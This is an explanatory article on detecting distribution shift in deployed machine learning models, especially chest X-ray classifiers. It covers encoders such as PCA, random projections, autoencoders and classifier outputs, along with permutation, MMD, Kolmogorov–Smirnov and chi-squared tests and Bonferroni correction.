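# Detecting distribution shift with a learned encoder and a two-sample test

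## Distribution shift, two-sample tests and the reason for an encoder

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Accuracy measured before deployment can be relied on for new data only if both come from the same probability distribution. After a shift, the old figure may still be right or badly wrong. Shift detection uses the model's inputs because they are available immediately, while in many applications the correct labels needed to check its predictions arrive late or never.

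*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a hospital that trains a classifier in August to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 0.1% of the training patients have the disease, and for several months the classifier flags about 0.1% of new patients. Then in January it flags 5% of a week's patients. The classifier hasn't changed, so the images must have. There may be an outbreak, or the hospital may have bought a new X-ray machine whose images the classifier misreads. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), an account of 17 imaging algorithms in use at Mayo Clinic, lists new scanners, new detector technologies and changed acquisition settings as examples of drift in radiology. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, an X-ray model did worse on images from a different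 equipment manufacturer.

How long the hospital would wait for labels depends on the disease. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, note that a diagnosis can follow the image by days, weeks or months. The wait is longer for breast screening, and *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* uses follow-up periods of 12 to 48 months to determine which women had cancer. Where a radiologist reads every image anyway, the reading can serve as a quick label. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, point out that this check disappears if software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, and suggest that radiologists review a random selection.

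### Covariate shift and label shift

Each input x has a label y. Training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y) and deployment data from q(x, y). Distribution shift means that p and q differ. In two named special cases, one part of the distribution stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes but the label probabilities given an input do not, so q(x, y) = q(x)p(y|x). For example, the hospital might start to admit older patients while any particular image still implies the same chance of pneumonia. Under label shift, the label proportions change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not, so q(x, y) = q(y)p(x|y). An outbreak fits this description because it raises the proportion of infected lungs without changing how they look. The two assumptions conflict. If the only input were whether the patient coughs, an epidemic would raise the probability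 of pneumonia given a cough, which would change p(y|x), the quantity that covariate shift holds constant. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024) observe in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* that real changes may mix both kinds of shift, and they warn that the literature uses several names for the same concept.

Covariate shift changes the distribution of x by definition, and label shift does so in all but contrived cases, so a monitor can in principle detect either from inputs alone. If only p(y|x) changes, as when physicians adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, the distribution of images stays the same and no test on unlabelled images can reveal the change.

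### Telling a shift from chance

Two batches of X-rays always differ somewhat, even when they come from the same clinic in the same month. A two-sample test checks whether the difference is larger than chance is likely to produce. One batch is the reference sample, which contains inputs known to come from the original distribution. The other is the target sample, which contains recent inputs that may come from a different distribution.

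The test starts from the null hypothesis that p(x) = q(x). It computes a statistic, a single number that tends to be large when the samples differ. The p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The operator fixes a significance level α in advance, often 0.05, and raises an alarm if the p-value is at or below α. The false alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when there is no shift, and a valid test keeps it at or below α. With α = 0.05 and one test a day, an operator should expect up to about one false alarm every 20 days.

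Power is the probability that a test raises an alarm when there is a shift. It depends on the particular shift and the sample sizes as well as on the test. A test is consistent if, for any fixed shift and fixed α, its power approaches 1 as the samples grow. This is a weak guarantee for a monitor, because a consistent test can still have low power on the 200 images that arrived this week.

### The permutation test

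The permutation test doesn't need a formula for how the statistic behaves under the null hypothesis, which some tests use to obtain the p-value. It relies on exchangeability instead. A collection of values is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint probability, as is the case for independent draws from one distribution. So if the null hypothesis is true and the draws are independent, every way of assigning the same set of "reference" and "target" labels to the values was equally likely.

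Four reference X-rays might have brightness readings of 2, 3, 5 and 6, and four target X-rays readings of 7, 8, 9 and 12. The statistic is the target mean minus the reference mean, 9 − 4 = 5. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight pooled values to call "target", and under exchangeability each has probability 1/70. Only the actual split gives a difference as large as 5, so the one-sided p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, the smallest possible with samples of this size. If the 6 and the 7 were swapped, two splits would reach the observed difference and the p-value would be 2/70. At α = 0.05, an alarm requires that at most three splits reach the observed difference, since 4/70 is about 0.057. With three values in each sample there are only 20 splits, so even perfect separation gives a p-value of 0.05.

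This argument holds for any distribution and any choice of statistic. Under the null hypothesis, the actual split has at most a 3/70 chance of being among the three most extreme, whether the statistic is a difference in means or something much more elaborate. A poor statistic reduces the test's power but does not change the false alarm rate. It is a more serious problem if the images are not exchangeable, for instance when successive images come from the same patient and therefore resemble one another.

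Realistic samples have too many possible splits to list them all. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) compared 200 reference chest X-rays with 200 target ones, which can be split in roughly 10^119 ways. They drew 999 splits at random, counted the number b with a statistic at least as large as the observed one, and took (1 + b)/1000 as the p-value. The added 1 counts the actual split, which is one of the equally likely arrangements. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.001, a limit now set by the number of random splits.

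### Why raw images are a weak basis for the test

A permutation test applied directly to pixels would have the correct false alarm rate, but it could lack the power to detect a shift. An X-ray scaled down to 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 numbers, and some of the best-known tests for such long lists lose power as the lists get longer.

The main evidence comes from *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014; usually cited as Ramdas et al., 2015, after the published version). It covers tests based on distances between pairs of points or on a kernel, a function that scores how similar two points are. The kernel statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance between two distributions' average positions in the space the kernel defines. Many people believed these tests worked well in high dimensions,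 and some simulations seemed to support this.

Reddi and colleagues attribute part of that belief to how the simulations increased the dimension. Let P be a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, and let Q be the same distribution with its mean moved away from the origin. As d increases, one can move the mean to (1, 0, …, 0), which changes one coordinate, or to (1, 1, …, 1), which changes all of them. When all of them change, each new dimension adds evidence of the difference, so a test may seem unaffected by dimension only because the task keeps getting easier. To prevent this, Reddi and colleagues hold the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence constant. The KL divergence is the average evidence per observation, measured as a log likelihood ratio, for someone who knows both distributions exactly. It equals 1/2 for the single-coordinate shift at every d, and d/2 when every coordinate moves.

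Against alternatives with constant KL divergence, power fell as dimension rose. The simulations covered Gaussians with different means, Laplace distributions with different means, and Gaussians that differed in the variance of one coordinate. The decline appeared at every bandwidth tried, the bandwidth being the distance scale on which the kernel judges similarity. A calculation suggests why. For Gaussians with variance σ² in each coordinate and means μ₁ and μ₂, and with the bandwidth at the median distance between points (a common default), the squared MMD is approximately

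MMD² ≈ ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² / (e σ² (d + 2)).

For a unit shift and unit variance, this comes to about 0.0036 at d = 100 and 0.000037 at d = 10,000, although the KL divergence between the distributions is the same in both cases. As the dimension grows, the test therefore has to distinguish a smaller number from zero. Earlier work had shown that the error in estimating MMD has a bound that does not grow with dimension. This bound does not guarantee that the test keeps its power, although readers took it as reassurance that it would.

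A shrinking MMD does not by itself prove that the test loses power, because the random variation in the statistic could shrink too. Reddi and colleagues rely on simulations to show that power falls, and leave a complete formal treatment to later work. Five years later, *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) still described the high-dimensional behaviour of these tests as largely unexplored. Lipton and colleagues overstate the effect when they cite Reddi and colleagues for the claim that high-dimensional two-sample tests are "exponentially harder", since the main finding is a polynomial decline in power. The MMD itself can shrink exponentially if the bandwidth is poorly chosen.

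For images, the condition on the alternatives matters most. A faint lesion that occupies a few dozen pixels resembles the single-coordinate shift, and tens of thousands of irrelevant pixels dilute it. A new detector that brightens the whole picture is closer to the case in which every coordinate moves, and a test on raw pixels might easily find that change. Neither comparison is exact, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. Shortening the input should therefore help most when the shift is small relative to the image. If some function could turn 50,176 pixels into 32 numbers and keep most of the difference between the two distributions, the test would have nearly the same evidence and far less irrelevant variation. It could not have more evidence, because applying a fixed function to the data never increases the KL divergence.

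### The two-stage pipeline

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the procedure that most later work follows. The first stage is an encoder, a fixed function that maps each high-dimensional input to a short vector, whose coordinates are called features. The encoder is usually a neural network or part of one. In the paper's experiments, several encoders reduced images of 784 or 3,072 numbers to 32 features. Another option, black box shift detection (BBSD), uses the outputs of a label classifier as the features, so a deployed classifier can also serve as the encoder.

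The operator fits the encoder on training data, freezes it, and then encodes a reference sample of held-out inputs. The reference inputs must be held out because a network may encode its training inputs differently from new ones, and that difference would look like a shift. During deployment, the operator collects consecutive inputs into a window, which is tested as one target sample, and encodes them with the same frozen encoder.

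The second stage applies a two-sample test to the encoded vectors, using either a per-feature or a kernel method. The per-feature method runs a separate univariate test on each feature, typically the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of single numbers. Because each of the K tests can raise a false alarm, a Bonferroni correction divides the significance level α by K. With α = 0.05 and 32 features, the smallest p-value must fall below about 0.0016 to signal a shift. The kernel method computes one MMD on the whole encoded vectors and uses a permutation test to obtain a single p-value, which the operator compares with α. This method can detect a change in how features vary together, even when the distribution of each individual feature is unchanged.

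### Testing a window and scoring a single input

Out-of-distribution detection, a related field, scores each input by how unusual it is. Rabanser and colleagues state that their framework cannot determine whether a given sample is in or out of distribution, and that with only one target example the problem becomes anomaly detection.

The January outbreak shows why the distinction matters in practice. Every X-ray from that week could be ordinary, since the classifier had seen pneumonia in training. The batch is abnormal because one patient in twenty is flagged, up from one in a thousand. A detector that scores images one at a time could therefore pass them all. Conversely, a single X-ray taken with the patient facing the wrong way deserves a high individual score but will hardly change the result of a test on 1,000 images. Dombrowski and colleagues associate drift with action on the model,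 such as retraining or withdrawal, while an out-of-distribution input casts doubt only on the prediction for that input.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both single-image scores and window tests on classifiers of aerial photographs. For one classifier and one change of image collection, six single-image scores reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. AUROC measures how reliably a score ranks a shifted image above an unshifted one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images generally detected the change more often as the windows grew, though their detection rates are not directly comparable with an AUROC. Window tests are also slower, because they have to wait for the window to fill, while a single-image score is ready almost as soon as the image arrives.

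## What an encoder preserves and what it hides

If p(x) and q(x) are the same distribution, any fixed encoder φ produces the same distribution of encoded vectors from both, so an encoder can't create a shift. It can hide one, because two different input distributions can produce the same distribution of encoded vectors. Lipton and colleagues state both facts for classifiers, but both hold for any measurable function, which includes every neural network in practical use.

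For the proof, let S be any set of encoded vectors and φ⁻¹(S) the set of inputs that φ maps into S. An encoded vector lies in S exactly when its input lies in φ⁻¹(S), so

q(φ(x) ∈ S) = q(x ∈ φ⁻¹(S)) = p(x ∈ φ⁻¹(S)) = p(φ(x) ∈ S).

The middle step uses p(x) = q(x). Since S could be any set, the encoded distributions are equal.

Encoding adds no false alarms. If a test on encoded vectors has a false alarm rate of at most α, the same limit applies when it is used as a test of the inputs. A permutation test also remains valid, because exchangeable inputs remain exchangeable after the same function is applied to each of them. However, the encoder must not depend on which inputs are in the reference sample and which are in the target sample, so an operator who trains an encoder to separate the two samples needs other data for the test.

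Now suppose that only the encoded distributions agree. Then p and q give the same probability to every set of the form φ⁻¹(S), the set of inputs whose encodings lie in S. If two inputs share an encoding, each such set contains both or neither, so p may strongly favour one input and q the other.

### A shift that no sample size reveals

Suppose each X-ray consists of just two numbers, brightness x₁ and sharpness x₂, which are independent standard normal variables in the reference distribution. A new machine lowers the mean sharpness from 0 to −3 but doesn't change brightness. If the encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, the encoded distribution is standard normal before and after. A valid test at α = 0.05 will then raise an alarm on at most 5% of windows, however many images each window holds, because consistency guarantees power only against differences in the encoded distribution. A test on x₂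 itself would detect the change from a handful of images. If the deployed classifier needs sharp edges to find pneumonia, its accuracy could collapse without an alarm.

An encoder that kept the sum x₁ + x₂ would detect this shift, because the mean of the sum falls from 0 to −3. It would miss the shift if the machine also raised the mean brightness to 3, because the mean of the sum would stay at 0. For any linear encoder with fewer outputs than inputs, the inputs can shift in some directions without changing the outputs.

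Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that shifts that leave the encoding unchanged are trivial to construct. They speculate that such shifts are very rare unless someone causes them deliberately, and they offer no defence against that case. How rare these shifts are must depend on what the encoder discards, which varies a good deal between encoders.

### Principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the training data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. The encoder keeps an input's coordinates along the first K directions. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, Rabanser and colleagues kept the first 32 directions, which accounted for roughly 80% of the variance, and discarded the other 3,040.

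Keeping the components with the highest variance makes sense for reconstructing an image, but less obviously for detecting a change. Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, works through the case of two standardised normal measurements with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, the principal component is their sum divided by √2, with variance 1 + ρ, and the minor component is their difference divided by √2, with variance 1 − ρ. When the mean of one measurement changes by 1, both components move by 0.71. With ρ = 0.9, that shift is only 0.51 standard deviations of the principal component but 2.24 of the minor one. The two measurements normally rise and fall together, so a gap between them stands out, but a PCA encoder that kept only the principal component would discard it.

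Whether the minor or the principal component is better to watch depends on the change. Tveten measures sensitivity by the Hellinger distance between a component's distributions before and after the change. By this measure, the minor component is more sensitive whenever one mean changes or one variance increases. If both means rise by the same amount, the minor component doesn't change. If one variance falls, the principal component is usually more sensitive, and if both variances change by the same factor, the two components are equally sensitive. In simulations with 20 and 100 dimensions, the minor components were more sensitive on average, but results varied widely between cases. Tveten drew the correlation matrices at random, and correlations in images are far more orderly, so these averages may not apply to images. Still, one would expect a new scanner or a processing fault to break a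 usual relationship between pixels, and PCA is liable to discard that kind of change.

### Random projections

A random projection multiplies the input by a matrix of random numbers that don't depend on the data. Rabanser and colleagues use a sparse version to save memory and time. With D input values and K features, each entry of the matrix is zero with probability 1 − 1/v, and otherwise +√(v/K) or −√(v/K) with equal probability. The paper gives v = 1/√D, but that would make the probability of a zero negative, so the intended value is presumably v = √D. For a digit image of 784 pixels, v is then 28, and each feature is a scaled, signed sum of about 28 pixels.

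The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. As stated in *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025), the lemma guarantees that if ε < 1 and q > 8 log n/ε², some linear map takes n points into q dimensions and multiplies each squared distance between them by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With q = 32, no ε meets both conditions for more than 54 points. The distances among several hundred encoded images may still be roughly preserved, but the lemma doesn't guarantee it.

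Fraiman and colleagues also present a stronger form of the Cramér–Wold theorem that is more directly relevant to testing. If two distributions differ and the moments of one of them don't grow too fast, the set of directions along which their projections agree has measure zero. Bounded pixel values satisfy the moment condition. An encoder that projected images onto even one direction drawn from a continuous distribution would therefore preserve some trace of the shift with probability 1. The encoder in the brightness example failed because its one direction was not random.

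An encoder may preserve very little of a shift. Take a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions whose mean moves by one unit. A random projection onto 32 dimensions keeps on average 32/784, or about 4%, of the squared distance between the means, so the KL divergence falls from 0.5 to about 0.02. According to *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection* (2011), random projection tends to preserve the statistical distance between the two hypotheses in a test of means, but in this example, where the variance is spread evenly over all dimensions, it loses most of that distance.

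A sparse projection also lacks the guarantee of probability 1, because its directions come from a finite set. For 784 pixels and 32 features, the probability that a given pixel has zero weight in every feature is (27/28)³², or about 0.31. The encoder therefore ignores nearly a third of the image on average, and more than half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 photograph. A change confined to the ignored values doesn't affect the features, so the test can't detect it. A second random matrix would ignore different values, but Fraiman and colleagues describe the number of projections needed for a reliable result as an open question in many applications.

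### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks, an encoder φ that compresses the input x and a decoder ψ that reconstructs it. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² over the training data. Shift detection uses only the trained encoder.

If both networks were linear, the best encoder would keep the same subspace as PCA. Nonlinear networks can follow curved patterns in the data, but training still favours whatever reduces the error summed over all pixels. The encoder can therefore leave out a faint lesion with almost no increase in error, but is much more likely to keep a change in overall exposure.

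Rabanser and colleagues also tried an untrained autoencoder, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer whose weights stay at their random initial values. This amounts to a nonlinear random projection. It isn't tuned to keep high-variance patterns or patterns that help with classification, and what it loses depends on the random weights. One practical advantage is that the operator doesn't need to hold out reference inputs for training.

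### The layers of a classifier

An operator can read features from a classifier at several depths. A typical image classifier computes a long vector, called the penultimate-layer embedding, then applies a linear map to get one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, and the hard prediction is the class with the largest number. Each stage is a fixed function of the one before, so a shift that leaves the distribution of embeddings unchanged also leaves the distributions of softmax outputs and hard predictions unchanged. However, a shift that clearly changes the distribution of embeddings may not change the distributions at the later stages.

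A classifier can discard much of the information in an embedding before it reaches a prediction. The embedding in ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 numbers. With two classes, the softmax outputs depend only on the difference between two scores, which is a single weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. If the embeddings change but the distribution of this sum doesn't, the distribution of the softmax outputs stays the same too. Hard predictions discard even more information. For example, if blurring lowers the typical output for a pneumonia patient from 0.95 to 0.6, the softmax outputs change but the predicted class doesn't. Rabanser and colleagues compare hard predictions with a chi-squared test, which uses only the number of inputs assigned to each class.

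In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured how much this coarseness increases error in a related problem, estimating new label proportions under label shift. A maximum likelihood method that used calibrated probabilities had a mean squared error up to 10 times lower than methods based on a table of hard predictions. The advantage vanished when they gave the same method only the hard predictions, so it must have come from the finer outputs. This doesn't settle which outputs are better for detection, since a test on fewer features can have more power.

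Almansour and Tonguz use the embeddings for their window tests. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, first reduce them to 32 principal components, which discards information in addition to what the network has already lost. They also expect a classifier's embeddings to be skewed towards its own task. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) raises a related difficulty for methods that score single inputs. Only a few feature dimensions help recognise unfamiliar data, and a model that has seen none of that data usually can't infer which ones.

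A network trained to classify images can retain more than their content. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) took embeddings from 47 frozen networks and trained a linear classifier on them to predict how each photograph had been taken or processed. Many of the networks retained this information. The classifier did best with networks trained to match images with captions, and for some of these it identified which of six levels of JPEG compression an image had undergone with more than 80% accuracy. To test for traces of the camera, they masked the central 95% of each photograph, which removed most of its subject. The classifier still named the manufacturer with more than 20% accuracy for every caption-trained network, against 11% for guessing among nine. No classifier could do better than guessing if embeddings had the same distribution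 for every manufacturer, so these encoders preserve at least part of the effect of a change of camera.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) trace this to correlations in the training data. For example, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, so information about the lens helps predict the subject. To test this explanation, they recompressed the ImageNet photographs so that the JPEG settings depended on the class to varying degrees, and trained a network on each version. As the dependence grew stronger, the JPEG settings could be predicted more accurately from the embeddings, and so could the camera manufacturer and aperture, which the experiment had not manipulated. With no dependence, the JPEG settings could barely be recovered. For an X-ray classifier, this suggests that the embeddings are more likely to reflect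 a change of scanner if scanner type and disease were correlated in the training set, which is also when a new scanner is most likely to make the predictions worse.

### Self-supervised features

Self-supervised training needs no labels. In its contrastive form, the algorithm makes two randomly altered copies of each image, for instance with different crops and colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar vectors and other images different ones. This explicitly rewards the network for ignoring the alterations. Roschewitz and colleagues' reason for recommending such encoders for shift detection, that they effectively summarise all the information in an image, therefore can't be right as a general description.

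Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, point out that a network trained to ignore colour may do badly at telling red cars from yellow ones. In *Improving Transferability of Representations via Augmentation-Aware Self-Supervision* (2021), stronger colour alterations during training reduced the measured information about colour in the features, and accuracy on flowers and food also fell. The same alterations can remove traces of the camera. Stojnić and colleagues added colour changes, blurring and conversion to greyscale to the training of an ordinary supervised network, and it became much less sensitive to both the camera and image processing. DINOv2, a popular self-supervised encoder, is trained with this set of alterations. Ramos and colleagues found that self-supervised networks generally retained the least information about image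 processing.

So the list of training alterations is the first thing to check before adopting a self-supervised encoder. If it includes random brightness changes, the encoder may be a poor choice for detecting a scanner that brightens its images. But such encoders detected many scanner changes in tests by Roschewitz and colleagues, which suggests that training often removes less information than it could.

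### When a classifier's predictions reveal every shift

An encoder can hide a distribution shift, but it can't hide a label shift if it is a suitable classifier. Lipton and colleagues prove this for hard predictions, and the theorem is the basis of BBSD. It concerns a fixed classifier f, which predicts the label ŷ = f(x) for an input x. The theorem makes three assumptions.

1. Label shift holds: p(x|y) = q(x|y) for every label y.
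2. Training covers the labels found in deployment: if q(y) > 0, then p(y) > 0.
3. The confusion matrix C is invertible. Its entry Cᵢⱼ = p(ŷ = i, y = j) is the probability that a training-distribution input has true label j and predicted label i.

Under these assumptions, p(y) = q(y) if and only if p(ŷ) = q(ŷ).

The proof begins with the fact that the prediction depends on the label only through the input. Inputs with a given label have the same distribution before and after the shift, and f is fixed, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). Let wⱼ = q(y = j)/p(y = j) be the factor by which label j has become more common. Summing over the labels gives

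q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(y = j) = Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ wⱼ.

The same sum with every wⱼ equal to 1 gives p(ŷ = i). Subtracting one from the other, and writing **1** for a vector of ones,

q(ŷ) − p(ŷ) = C(w − **1**).

If the label proportions have not changed, w = **1** and the right-hand side is zero. Conversely, if the predictions have the same distribution, then C(w − **1**) = 0, so w = **1** because C is invertible. Under label shift, equal label proportions imply equal input distributions, so one predicted label per image is enough to detect any shift, given sufficient data.

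The classifier may be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, as long as it responds differently enough to the different labels for C to have an inverse. If C has a column for every possible label, the second assumption is redundant, because a disease absent from training would give a column of zeros and C would have no inverse.

Garg and colleagues extend the condition to other encoders. Under label shift, the distribution of an encoded vector z for a given label stays fixed, so

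q(z) − p(z) = Σ_y [q(y) − p(y)] p(z|y).

If the distributions p(z|y) are linearly independent, the sum is zero only when the label proportions are unchanged. Otherwise some changes in the proportions cancel. For example, if the encoded images of one disease were distributed like an equal mixture of those of two others, that disease could replace equal numbers of the other two without changing q(z). Linear independence can hold for softmax outputs when it fails for hard predictions. A classifier may never predict a rare disease, which makes one row of the confusion matrix C zero, but still assign the disease a higher probability when it is present. Lipton and colleagues suggest using softmax outputs or merging some of the classes in such cases.

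### A worked example

Suppose a classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. If a proportion π of patients are sick, the flagged share is

0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.7π.

When prevalence rises from 10% to 30%, the share of patients flagged rises from 17% to 31%. This 14-point rise is 0.7 times the 20-point rise in prevalence, and 0.7 is the difference between the rates at which the classifier flags sick patients (80%) and healthy ones (10%). A classifier that flagged 40% of both groups would have a confusion matrix with no inverse. It would flag 40% of patients at any prevalence, so its predictions would not reveal an epidemic. A classifier with the original rates reversed, flagging 10% of the sick and 80% of the healthy, would detect the change as well as the original, because its flagged share would fall by 14 points.

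Solving the equation for π also gives an estimate of the new prevalence from the flagged share. Epidemiologists published this kind of estimator for screening tests in 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper.

All of this assumes label shift. Suppose prevalence stays at 10%, but a new X-ray machine causes the classifier to flag 25.6% of healthy patients. The flagged share is again 31%. An alarm would be correct, since the images have changed, but the inferred prevalence of 30% would be wrong. *Learning to Test* (2026) also notes that, for learned encoders in general, a change in the encoded distribution may come from changes within a class unless label shift is assumed.

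The errors can also cancel. If prevalence triples to 30% while the new machine reduces the detection rate among the sick from 80% to 33%, the flagged share is 0.3 × 0.33 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 17%. The distribution of hard predictions is the same as before, although two-thirds of a much larger group of sick patients now go undetected. The softmax outputs might reveal the change. Lipton and colleagues also propose a check on the label shift assumption. The operator weights labelled reference inputs by the estimated w and uses a kernel to compare them with the target sample. A difference too large to be explained by sampling error counts against label shift.

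### Choosing the classifier

Invertibility is a yes-or-no condition, and a matrix that barely satisfies it is of little use with a finite sample. The smallest singular value of C, written σ_min, measures how safely the condition holds. It is the smallest factor by which C can scale the length of a vector, so the equation from the proof gives

‖q(ŷ) − p(ŷ)‖ ≥ σ_min ‖w − **1**‖.

A label shift of a given size must therefore move the predictions by at least σ_min times that size. In the example with 10% prevalence, σ_min is about 0.077, compared with 0.1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for the one that flags both groups at the same rate. Lipton and colleagues also prove a bound on the squared error of the estimated w that grows as 1/σ_min², and they suggest choosing the classifier with the largest σ_min. The operator can estimate σ_min before deployment because it requires only labelled data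 from the original distribution.

σ_min is a limited guide. It describes the label shift that is hardest to detect, which may not be the one that occurs. Even a perfect classifier can't have a σ_min above the frequency of the rarest label, so σ_min is only useful for comparing classifiers for the same data. It also doesn't measure sensitivity to covariate shift, so the classifier with the largest σ_min might be the one least sensitive to the scanner.

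Lipton and colleagues tested detection on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They split the 60,000 training images at random into equal training, validation and test sets, then removed a fraction δ of the fives from the training and validation sets. They trained a small network with 256 hidden units to classify the digits, making five passes over the training set, and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare its outputs on the validation and test sets.

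With δ = 0, the p-values were uniformly distributed, as they should be when there is no shift. With half the fives removed, which reduces them from about 9% of the images to just under 5%, the method had more power than a kernel test on the raw pixels and nearly as much as an oracle that compared the true labels, which no monitor would have in practice. With 80% of the fives removed, a network trained for one pass gave much lower power than one trained for five passes. Its σ_min was also lower, consistent with the advice on choosing a classifier. The experiment shows BBSD under close to ideal conditions, because it satisfies the label shift assumption by construction and the digits are easy to classify.

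## Testing each feature separately with a Bonferroni correction

The encoder turns the two samples into two tables, each with one row per input and one column for each of the K features. Per-feature testing compares the tables one column at a time. It needs a two-sample test for one-dimensional data and a rule for turning the K p-values into one decision.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

For a given feature, let F(z) be the proportion of the n reference inputs whose value is at most z, and G(z) the same proportion for the m target inputs. The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two curves:

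D = max over z of |F(z) − G(z)|.

In the earlier brightness example, the reference readings were 2, 3, 5 and 6, and the target readings were 7, 8, 9 and 12. At z = 6, the reference curve is at 1 and the target curve is at 0, so the largest gap between them is D = 1. If the 6 and the 7 swapped samples, D would fall to 0.75.

D depends only on the order of the pooled values, so changing a feature's units or taking its logarithm leaves D unchanged. When there is no shift, D also has the same distribution for every continuous feature, and one threshold can serve them all. Wong (2022), in *Distribution shift*, gives the large-sample rule, which reports a difference at level a if

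D > c(a) √((n + m)/(nm)), where c(a) = √(−ln(a/2)/2).

In large samples without a shift, the probability that D√(nm/(n + m)) exceeds x is close to 2e^(−2x²). Setting this equal to a and solving for x gives the constant c(a). At a = 0.05, c(a) is 1.358, so with 100 inputs in each sample, the test rejects when D exceeds 0.192.

The KS test has little power to detect changes that affect few inputs. Suppose a proportion δ of the target inputs changes and the rest have the same distribution as before. The true target curve is then a mixture of the old curve with weight 1 − δ and a new curve with weight δ, so the true gap can't exceed δ however drastic the change. If a fault affects 10% of the images, each sample needs about 370 images for the threshold to fall to 0.10, the largest possible true gap.

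### The Cramér–von Mises and chi-squared tests

The Cramér–von Mises test can replace the KS test. It sums the squared gap between the two empirical distribution functions over all the pooled values, whereas the KS test uses only the largest gap. This makes it more sensitive to a moderate gap over a wide range of values and less sensitive to a gap over a narrow range.

Neither test suits hard predictions, because class names have no order, so Rabanser and colleagues use Pearson's chi-squared test for them. The observed counts O form a table with a row for each sample and a column for each of the C classes. The expected count E in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. The statistic is the sum of (O − E)²/E over all cells, and without a shift it approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. This is one test for all the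 classes, so it needs no correction.

The classifier's hard predictions work better than its probabilities for detecting the pneumonia outbreak. Suppose the classifier flags none of 200 reference X-rays and 10 of 200 target ones. The expected count of flagged images is 5 in each sample, so the chi-squared statistic is 10.3 and the p-value is about 0.001. If the classifier's probabilities for the other patients haven't changed, the distributions of the pneumonia probability in the two samples differ by only about 0.05. With samples of this size, the KS test detects a shift only if the difference is at least 0.136. The probabilities contain all the information in the hard predictions, but the KS test is not very sensitive to a difference confined to one patient in twenty.

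### The Bonferroni bound

With 32 independent features each tested at level 0.05, 81% of windows would give a false alarm. The Bonferroni level α/K prevents this.

If the inputs haven't shifted, no feature has shifted, so each p-value Pᵢ satisfies P(Pᵢ ≤ c) ≤ c for every c. Therefore

P(some Pᵢ ≤ α/K) ≤ Σᵢ P(Pᵢ ≤ α/K) ≤ K × α/K = α.

The proof starts with the union bound (also called Boole's inequality): the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. This holds however the events depend on one another, so the proof assumes nothing about the dependence between the p-values, as Hemerik (2026) stresses in *Multiple Testing*. Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction because they couldn't make strong assumptions about how an encoder's features depend on one another. The guarantee covers the K tests on a single window but doesn't extend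 to testing one window after another.

Holm's procedure is a well-known improvement on Bonferroni's, but it raises an alarm on exactly the same windows, so it doesn't help to decide whether there has been a shift. It first compares the smallest p-value with α/K, as Bonferroni does, and stops if that p-value is too large. After r features have passed, it compares the next smallest p-value with a higher threshold, α/(K − r), so it may flag more features than Bonferroni. For example, suppose there are 32 features, α is 0.05, and the two smallest p-values are 0.0010 and 0.00160. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.00156, so it flags only the first feature. Holm compares the second p-value with 0.05/31, or 0.00161, and flags that feature too.

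### What more features cost

Each extra feature lowers the significance level for every test and so raises the gap that the KS test requires. The table below assumes α = 0.05. Its last column gives how large each sample must be to bring the threshold down to 0.192, the threshold for one feature with 100 inputs in each sample.

| Features | Level for each test | KS gap needed, 100 inputs per sample | Inputs per sample for a threshold of 0.192 |
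|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.192 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.245 | 162 |
| 32 | 0.0016 | 0.267 | 194 |
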